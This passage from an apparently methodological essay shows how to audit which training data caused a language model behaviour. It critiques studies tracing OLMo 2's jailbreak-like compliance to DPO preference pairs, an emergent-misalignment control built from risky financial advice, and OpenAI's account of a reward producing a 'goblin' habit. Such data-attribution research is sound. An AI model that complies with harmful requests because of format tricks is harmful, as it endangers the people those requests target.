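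A trusted approximation method could also replace the removal runs, but using it that way would assume the causal effect that the experiment was supposed to measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start with several models trained on the full data, calculate how each model's weights would change if the suspected examples had less influence, and shift the weights accordingly. Each original model is then paired with an approximate retrained version. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the approximate versions' results were closer than the original models' results to those of models actually retrained on the reduced data. An auditor could use such predictions to decide which deletions to test.

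### Repeating only the end of training

If the suspected data came late in training, the auditor can start from a checkpoint saved just before it and train several branches, some with the data and some without. Repeating the last 1 percent of a run by Madaan and colleagues would take about 153 GPU-hours, so 100 branches would use as much compute as one full run.

Branches from a late checkpoint have less time to drift apart than full reruns, and Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances matter much less late in training. But branches from one checkpoint share the same earlier run, so twenty of them can establish the late data's effect only on models with that history. They can't establish how often the recipe produces the behavior, because another run might already show the behavior by that point, or be unable to acquire it from so little data. To generalize, the auditor needs checkpoints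 from several separate runs.

The result of a branch also depends on where the data appears in training. If nautical text is spread evenly through pretraining, a checkpoint saved before the last 1 percent has already been trained on 99 percent of that text, and deleting the rest may change nothing. Moving all the nautical text to the end would let the branch leave it out, but would also test a different recipe, in which the model sees that text last.

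The shortest possible branch is a single training step. *LoRIF* uses a one-step measure called the tail-patch score for models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, where training on many subsets would have taken too much compute. The score is how much more probable a text becomes after the finished model trains for one step on the examples ranked as most influential for that text. On GPT-2, where retraining was also feasible, attribution methods with higher tail-patch scores generally predicted the results of retraining better. The exception was a method that ranks examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the text.

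That agreement supports using the score to compare attribution methods. It is weaker evidence of where a behavior came from, because the step adds data to a finished model. A model might respond strongly to one more nautical example even if it learned its phrase from something else. The size of the response also depends on the step's settings, which the researchers tuned by hand for the larger models.

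### Smaller models and finer measurements

The compute needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 410 million weights, trained on as much text as the 7-billion-weight model, would need around 900 GPU-hours, so 17 such runs would take about as much compute as one run of the larger model. The auditor could then run all the arms, but would learn the occurrence rates of the small model's recipe, which may not carry over to the larger one. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect of insecure code in only two of 12 models, and Zhao and colleagues found abilities whose occurrence rates changed with model size.

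A proxy can also be too weak to show the behavior at all. Madaan and colleagues' models scored 25.9 percent on MMLU after training on 210 billion tokens, and guessing gives 25 percent. A 13-billion-parameter model they trained on the same mixture improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. Deleting text from the shorter runs' training data could not have lowered their MMLU scores by much, however important the text was.

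Changing the format of a test can make scores vary less between training runs. MMLU normally asks for the letter of the correct answer. When Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers themselves, the standard deviation across the final models fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points, and the average score rose to 37.5 percent. Scores on the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models, so the easier format is a reasonable substitute in early experiments.

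Proxies are most useful for choosing which groups of examples to test at full size. With 20 suspected groups, testing every deletion at full size took 399 runs in the earlier calculation. If screening with small models first narrows the list to one group, the auditor can test it with 20 new full-size runs, ten in each of two arms. Because the claim then rests on this test alone, it needs no correction for the other 19 groups. But if the small models never acquire the habit, or acquire it from other data, the screening will miss the real cause.

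A finer measurement can reduce the number of reruns needed at any model size. The auditor can record the probability, or its logarithm, that the model gives to "as the sailors say" after a fixed set of prompts, instead of counting replies that contain the phrase. This removes the noise of sampling replies and avoids a cutoff that discards information. Madaan and colleagues compared the signal-to-noise ratio (the average score divided by its standard deviation across the ten seeds) for ordinary accuracy and for the probability given to answers. Probabilities had a higher ratio on every benchmark they compared.

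But that ratio exaggerates the advantage because the average includes the score from guessing. On a two-choice test, guessing gives each answer a probability of about 0.5, which the ratio counts as signal. The last two columns subtract the guessing score first, assuming that guessing splits the probability evenly among the options.

| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, probability | Above guessing, accuracy | Above guessing, probability |
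|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (science questions) | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |

By this standard, probabilities are better on the two smaller tests and worse on the two larger ones, plausibly because accuracy is coarser on a short test and a finer measure helps more there. An auditor needs a different ratio, the change caused by the deletion divided by the standard deviation across runs. A few pilot runs can show which measure does better on that ratio for the behavior being studied. Where runs fall into two separate groups, a finer measure will usually show the same two groups.

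A large change in the logarithm of a phrase's probability can also make almost no difference to what users see. If a deletion lowers the probability from one in a million to one in ten million, the logarithm changes as much as in a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the assistant would almost never have used the phrase even without the deletion. To claim that the habit disappeared, the auditor still has to count how many replies contain the phrase.

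### Stopping early

An auditor can save runs by starting with same-data reruns, because the results may end the inquiry before the auditor deletes any training examples. Three reruns will all lack the habit 94 percent of the time if it appears in 2 percent of runs, but only 6 percent of the time if it appears in 60 percent. If the auditor stops when all three lack the habit, they can't falsely claim that the nautical examples caused it, but they may miss a real effect.

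Stopping early to declare success is riskier. If an auditor tests a graded behavior at the 0.05 level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a deletion that does nothing has about a 14 percent chance of producing a false positive. The auditor can correct for this by fixing the number of tests in advance and dividing the 0.05 threshold among them.

Suppose the auditor plans to test the results after 5 and after 12 runs per arm, with a threshold of 0.025 each time, and no removal run has the habit. The experiment can stop at the first test if four of the five full-data runs have the habit (p = 0.024), and five of 12 are enough at the second (p = 0.019). If 90 percent of full-data runs have the habit, the experiment ends at the first test 92 percent of the time and uses 5.6 runs per arm on average. If only half do, it has 81 percent power and uses 10.7 runs per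 arm on average, slightly more than the 10 that a fixed design needs. The plan suits an auditor who doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth.

A developer who already knows how often the habit occurs on the full data can update a likelihood ratio after every removal run. If the known rate p is 0.6 and the predicted rate after removal q is 0.05, each run without the habit multiplies the ratio by 2.4 and each run with it divides the ratio by 12. Under Wald's sequential test, the developer accepts the causal claim when the ratio reaches 16 and rejects it when the ratio falls to about 0.21. These limits correspond to a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power.

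The test can accept the claim after four removal runs in a row without the habit, or reject it after the first run if that run shows the habit. If the examples matter as much as predicted, the test takes about four runs on average, no fewer than a fixed design. If they are irrelevant, it takes about two, so most of the saving comes from rejecting wrong claims early.

The test depends heavily on the assumed value of p. If the true rate were 0.3 and the deletion did nothing, there would still be a 24 percent chance that the first four removal runs all lacked the habit, in which case the developer would accept a false claim.

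Stopping at a striking result also exaggerates the estimated effect, because experiments that happen to start with large differences end early. An early stop can support the claim that the deletion lowers the occurrence rate. To estimate the size of the drop, the auditor should continue to a number of runs fixed in advance or estimate the rates again from new runs.

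## Which published claims about the causes of behavior hold up?

Two of three recent explanations for unplanned behavior partly hold up. Xiao and Aranguri traced harmful answers in an open model to its preference data. Their main result holds up, but their ranking of attribution methods doesn't. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee found that deleting data suspected of causing a behavior usually changed it no more than deleting random data. Their one positive result, on refusals, is well supported, but their negative results rule out only large effects. The third explanation, in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), attributes a verbal habit to a reward signal. It is plausible, but OpenAI reports no controlled retraining.

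### Harmful answers in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused nearly every harmful request. After DPO, it still refused most such requests on their own, but it complied about 7 percent of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In one example, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95 of 100 replies when the request included the word limit.

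Xiao and Aranguri claim that some of the preference pairs taught the model to do this. The dataset's developers collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen response. For some harmful requests, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused, so DPO trained the model to prefer complying.

To find these pairs, they started with 150 prompts that only the DPO model complied with, and only when the instruction was added. For each prompt, they fed a harmful reply and a harmless reply into the pre-DPO model and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. They averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences is their probe. They then calculated the same difference for every preference pair, chosen minus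 rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe's direction.

They then deleted the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the same fine-tuned model. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs and with four other rankings. One, the vector bank, compares each pair with the 150 differences separately and keeps the best match. Another uses gradients, and two use scores from a language model. They generated 100 replies to each of 120 prompts with every retrained model, and GPT-5-mini judged which replies were harmful. With no pairs deleted, 7.63 percent of replies were judged harmful.

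| How they chose the deleted pairs | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Vector bank | 4.98% | 5.86% | 4.52% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Toxicity score | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Toxicity and instruction-following score | 3.17% | 3.52% | 4.25% |

Each rate appears to come from one training run, since the paper and its appendices give a single figure per condition and mention no seeds or repeat runs. In a web version of the paper, Xiao and Aranguri explain that the 7.63 percent baseline comes from a model retrained on the unchanged data. This makes the figure more useful, because it comes from a same-data rerun rather than the discovery run. They selected the 120 prompts from a public collection of real user prompts, based on format and not on how the model had answered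 them.

The reported margins of error, between 0.2 and 0.5 points, come from resampling the prompts and leave out variation between runs. The random deletions show that this variation matters. Deleting 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18 percent, while deleting 30,000 gave 6.67 percent, and the reported intervals don't overlap. The margins may be too narrow even as a measure of variation between prompts. With 12,000 replies and a rate of 7.63 percent, random variation in the replies alone would give a margin of about 0.48 points, but the paper reports 0.36.

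### A range for chance

Xiao and Aranguri don't estimate the run-to-run variance, but their controls allow a rough estimate. The following calculation is not in their paper. It treats the baseline and the three random deletions as four runs of one recipe, with an average of 7.32 percent and a standard deviation of 0.72 points. A 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which one more run of that recipe should fall, is

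7.32 ± 3.18 × 0.72 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 4.8 to 9.9 percent

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because four runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

The calculation assumes that deleting up to 8 percent of the pairs at random doesn't change the rate, that the four results are independent, and that rates across runs follow a bell curve. Four results are too few to check the last assumption. If one run in ten came out far below the rest, a set of four would include none of these low runs about two-thirds of the time.

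Deleting the probe's top 30,000 pairs left 2.86 percent, which is well below this range. That is the lowest of 15 targeted results, so quoting it alone exaggerates the evidence. The full set is more convincing because all 15 targeted deletions gave lower rates than any of the four controls. If no deletion made any difference, the chance of the controls having the four highest of the 19 rates would be 1 in 3,876, whether or not the rates follow a bell curve.

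The random deletions also make it unlikely that the effect came merely from having 30,000 fewer pairs. Training probably didn't fail in general either, since the model scored 72.9 percent on a math test after the pairs chosen by the probe were deleted and 72.5 percent before. The claim that these preference pairs promote harmful compliance therefore holds up, at least for DPO runs from this one fine-tuned model.

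The size of the effect is much less certain. Xiao and Aranguri report a 63 percent reduction. If targeted runs vary as much as the four controls do, the 2.86 percent rate after the deletion is 4.5 percentage points below the controls, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 7.0. The behavior's rate was close to zero before DPO, and the deletion didn't eliminate the behavior, so other pairs probably contribute.

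### Claims that one run per method can't support

Xiao and Aranguri also conclude that the probe ranks pairs better than the other methods when they delete many pairs. At 30,000 deletions, the probe's rate was 0.75 points below that of the toxicity score. With a standard deviation of 0.72 points, estimated from four runs, two single runs would have to differ by about 3.2 points for the difference to be significant. Even the 2.92-point gap between the probe and the gradient method is smaller than that. Confirming a true difference of 0.75 points would take about 15 runs per method. Smaller gaps would be significant if runs vary less when the rate is low, which is possible but would take reruns to establish.

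The suggested explanation is that gradients become noisy over many dissimilar examples, while similarity between activations stays reliable. But the vector bank also uses activations, and its results got worse and then better as the deletions grew. New seeds could easily change the order of the methods, but they wouldn't change the probe's lower cost. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 with gradients and $500 with the language-model judge.

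Their largest reduction from editing individual pairs came from switching labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. Switching the probe's top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.66 percent, 78 percent below the baseline. Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96 percent, so the targeted switch's rate was 67 percent below that of the random control. The random switches may have weakened DPO in general, since the math score fell to 68.5 percent. At 12,000 switches, random pairs gave a lower rate than the probe's pairs (5.16 percent versus 6.33 percent), so a single run per condition could have led to the opposite conclusion.

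Another experiment deleted every pair containing an answer from any of four source models, chosen because their answers appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. Deleting pairs from the four models picked using the vector bank lowered the rate to 1.17 percent, but it also removed at least 24 percent of the data, three times as much as the largest random control. The toxicity ranking picked four entirely different models, and deleting their pairs lowered the rate to 3.03 percent. Harmful pairs may be common across many sources, or deleting any four sources may help. A control that deletes four randomly chosen sources would distinguish these explanations.

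Results from other models partly support the broader claim that preference training can weaken refusals. Xiao and Aranguri found the same behavior in the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, which complied about 25 percent of the time. In follow-up work, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, trained base models with 8 to 70 billion weights on two open preference datasets and found that they became less robust to certain harmful requests. The side effect therefore recurs, but these experiments didn't test which pairs cause it.

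The follow-up also found much narrower effects. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that preference training made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The first step in testing such a specific quirk would be to check whether it appears in another training run.

### Ordinary habits in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee asked whether the same approach works for habits that most assistants share. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that concentrates on math, code, reasoning and instructions. To make retraining affordable, they used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviors that were stronger after fine-tuning:

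- bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- politically liberal answers
- answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Researchers ranked the training examples for each behavior using a language-model judge, a probe, a method based on changes in activations, and a gradient-based method called EK-FAC. They then deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. For every behavior except refusal, targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion. Deleting the top-ranked 10 percent didn't make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples combine "valid" with a word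 such as "feeling" or "concern".

The post mentions no seeds or repeated conditions. An unlucky run or a small test could make a deletion seem to do nothing when it had a real effect. Each behavior's test had 100 questions. If each reply counts as either showing the behavior or not, two models with rates near 50 percent would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance in the replies became an unlikely explanation, and variation between runs would raise that figure. If one random deletion served as the control for every method, an unusually low score in that run would also have made all the methods look ineffective.

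The results agree across several methods and two sizes of deletion, which makes a large missed effect unlikely. Rosser and Lee also deleted data in successive steps, using the judge's ranking for presenting both sides. The behavior declined at about the same rate as under random deletion, and the judge's ranking never did better than random. They tried only this combination of ranking and behavior because each line on the graph took more than two hours.

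In one run, Rosser and Lee deleted the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks, and this seemed to remove that behavior. But the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviors, because fine-tuning had largely failed to turn it into an assistant. Without those other measurements, they might have reported a successful attribution. Rerunning the same deletion would show whether the seed or the missing data caused the failure.

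### The positive control

Rosser and Lee first tested whether their methods could find the responsible data in a case where the answer was already known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete. The last row of the table shows the result of deleting exactly the financial advice, using the known labels. The misalignment rate comes from 100 replies to each of eight questions.

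| Method | Financial examples deleted | Ordinary examples deleted | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The runs differ in how much of the financial advice they removed, which helps make up for the lack of repeats. Misalignment fell as the runs removed more of it, except that EK-FAC deleted slightly more than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. If misalignment rates were unrelated to the number of financial examples, an order at least this regular would arise about once in 420 times. The table therefore supports the claim that the financial advice caused the misalignment. The activation method may have found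 more influential examples, or the exception may be due to run-to-run variance, which can be considerable for emergent misalignment.

This control shows that the deletion procedure works, but it was an easy test. The responsible data made up half of the training set, came from one source, and produced a behavior that the other half didn't. A method could pass it and still fail to find a few dozen influential examples among 25,000 assorted ones.

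### Why refusal was different

Refusal fell more after targeted deletion than after random deletion, and Rosser and Lee also tested whether adding documents would increase it. They first trained a model only on coding problems, which didn't increase refusals. When they added the 25 percent of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusals reappeared at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top-ranked 10 percent.

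Deleting the documents lowered refusals, and adding them to different data raised refusals, so one lucky run can't explain both results. Xiao and Aranguri don't describe a control that added an equal number of random documents. Random documents from the full dataset would include some refusals and might also have restored the behavior, so the add-back test is stronger evidence that data outside the coding problems affects refusals than that the rankings are accurate. Their positive result is also limited to refusals. A search can pick out harmful requests and their answers fairly easily, but a habit such as presenting both sides can appear in answers on almost any subject.

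Most of the other behaviors appeared even when the training data contained only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker in these models. Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through weak signals spread over nearly all the data, so no small group of examples matters. Or the mid-trained model may already have the habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data brings out.

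To test the persona explanation, they began the model's thinking with "Okay," and let it continue. This made the mid-trained model act more like the fine-tuned one on every behavior except refusal, and it eliminated the difference on some behaviors. They also took a version of OLMo 3 that had skipped mid-training and fine-tuned it for four times as long. Targeted deletion then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Both results favor the persona explanation, but they don't rule out weak signals in the data, and both explanations could be true.

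Part of the apparent change may also come from how the behaviors were measured. The judge rated only 14.5 percent of the mid-trained model's responses as usable assistant answers, compared with 49 percent for the fine-tuned model and 98 percent for the officially released one. A model that rambles will rarely present both sides of a question, whatever its tendencies, so anything that improves its answers in general can look like the cause of a particular habit.

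The bold-formatting result is in dispute. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training documents and found that the model used bold text just as often. A commenter on the post, who tried a quick replication with Claude's help, reported that removing bold did reduce bolding when applied to the right data, and suggested that the original experiment had changed only the coding data. The two experiments also had different starting rates. In the original, the model used bold in 29 percent of answers before fine-tuning and 96 percent after, but the commenter found bold in 69 percent of answers before fine-tuning. If the starting rate was really 69 percent, fine-tuning added 27 points instead of 67, so any change in the data would have a much smaller increase to undo.

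The reader warned that the replication might have subtle errors, and different questions or a different chat format could also explain the gap. This result can't support a conclusion either way until someone runs both versions on the same questions with several seeds.

Rosser and Lee's evidence supports a narrower claim than their title. They used a small LoRA recipe on a model that had already seen assistant-like data, and found that deleting up to a quarter of the examples rarely removed a general habit. The examples may still have affected how often the habit appeared, and full fine-tuning might give a different result.

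### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's case closely resembles the assistant that says "as the sailors say". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced it to the training for Nerdy, an optional personality. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to metaphors with creatures, and the habit then spread to answers without that personality. The evidence has several parts:

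| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions | The deployed model used the word far more with this personality | Whether the reward, the personality's instructions or its users' questions explain the difference |
| In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same task | Training favored the habit | Whether the reward was strong enough to cause the increase |
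| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | The habit wasn't limited to the personality | Whether the Nerdy reward caused both increases |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Later models could learn the habit from examples | Whether they would have acquired it without them |

None of this evidence comes from repeated retraining, and OpenAI doesn't describe any two runs that differed only in the suspected reward. Comparing GPT-5.1, 5.4 and 5.5 can't isolate the reward's effect either, because developers change many things between releases. The habit returned in successive models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one seed. But these models aren't independent runs, since OpenAI suspects that text written by earlier models passed the habit on through the fine-tuning data.

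Usage data can show where a habit appears, with no need to retrain the model. By OpenAI's figures, the word "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. Seed variance can't explain this difference, because both kinds of response come from the same weights. But the Nerdy prompt asks for "playful use of language" and tells the model that the world is strange, which might lead even a model that never received the reward to mention goblins. People who choose the personality may also ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI could separate the prompt's effect from that of users' questions by giving the model the same questions with and without the prompt, but this wouldn't show what training contributed.

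The reward comparison is stronger evidence because it examines part of the training process directly, and a reward that favors goblins could plausibly make the model mention them more. But answers with creature words may also be livelier in other ways, and the reward may have favored that liveliness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and scoring them again would isolate the word's effect on the score. Neither test would show how common the habit would have been without the reward.

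The parallel rise with and without the prompt fits OpenAI's account that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, but a different reward that favored playful language everywhere could also have caused it. These explanations can't be distinguished from a single training run. Testing whether the rate without the prompt would have risen anyway requires a run without the Nerdy reward.

Two later changes don't test the explanation. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but this changed the prompts the model received, not its training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This doesn't refute the explanation, because OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

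OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread beyond the personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* names the personality training as the cause without that qualification. The direct evidence makes the reward a likely contributor, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the habit it caused.

A controlled test could start several reinforcement learning runs from one checkpoint, half with the Nerdy reward and half without it, and count how often each resulting model mentions goblins on the same prompts. To measure what the fine-tuning examples containing creature words contributed, OpenAI would also need runs that keep the reward but leave out those examples. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. If the next model never mentions goblins, the problem will be fixed for users, but it won't be clear which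 change fixed it.
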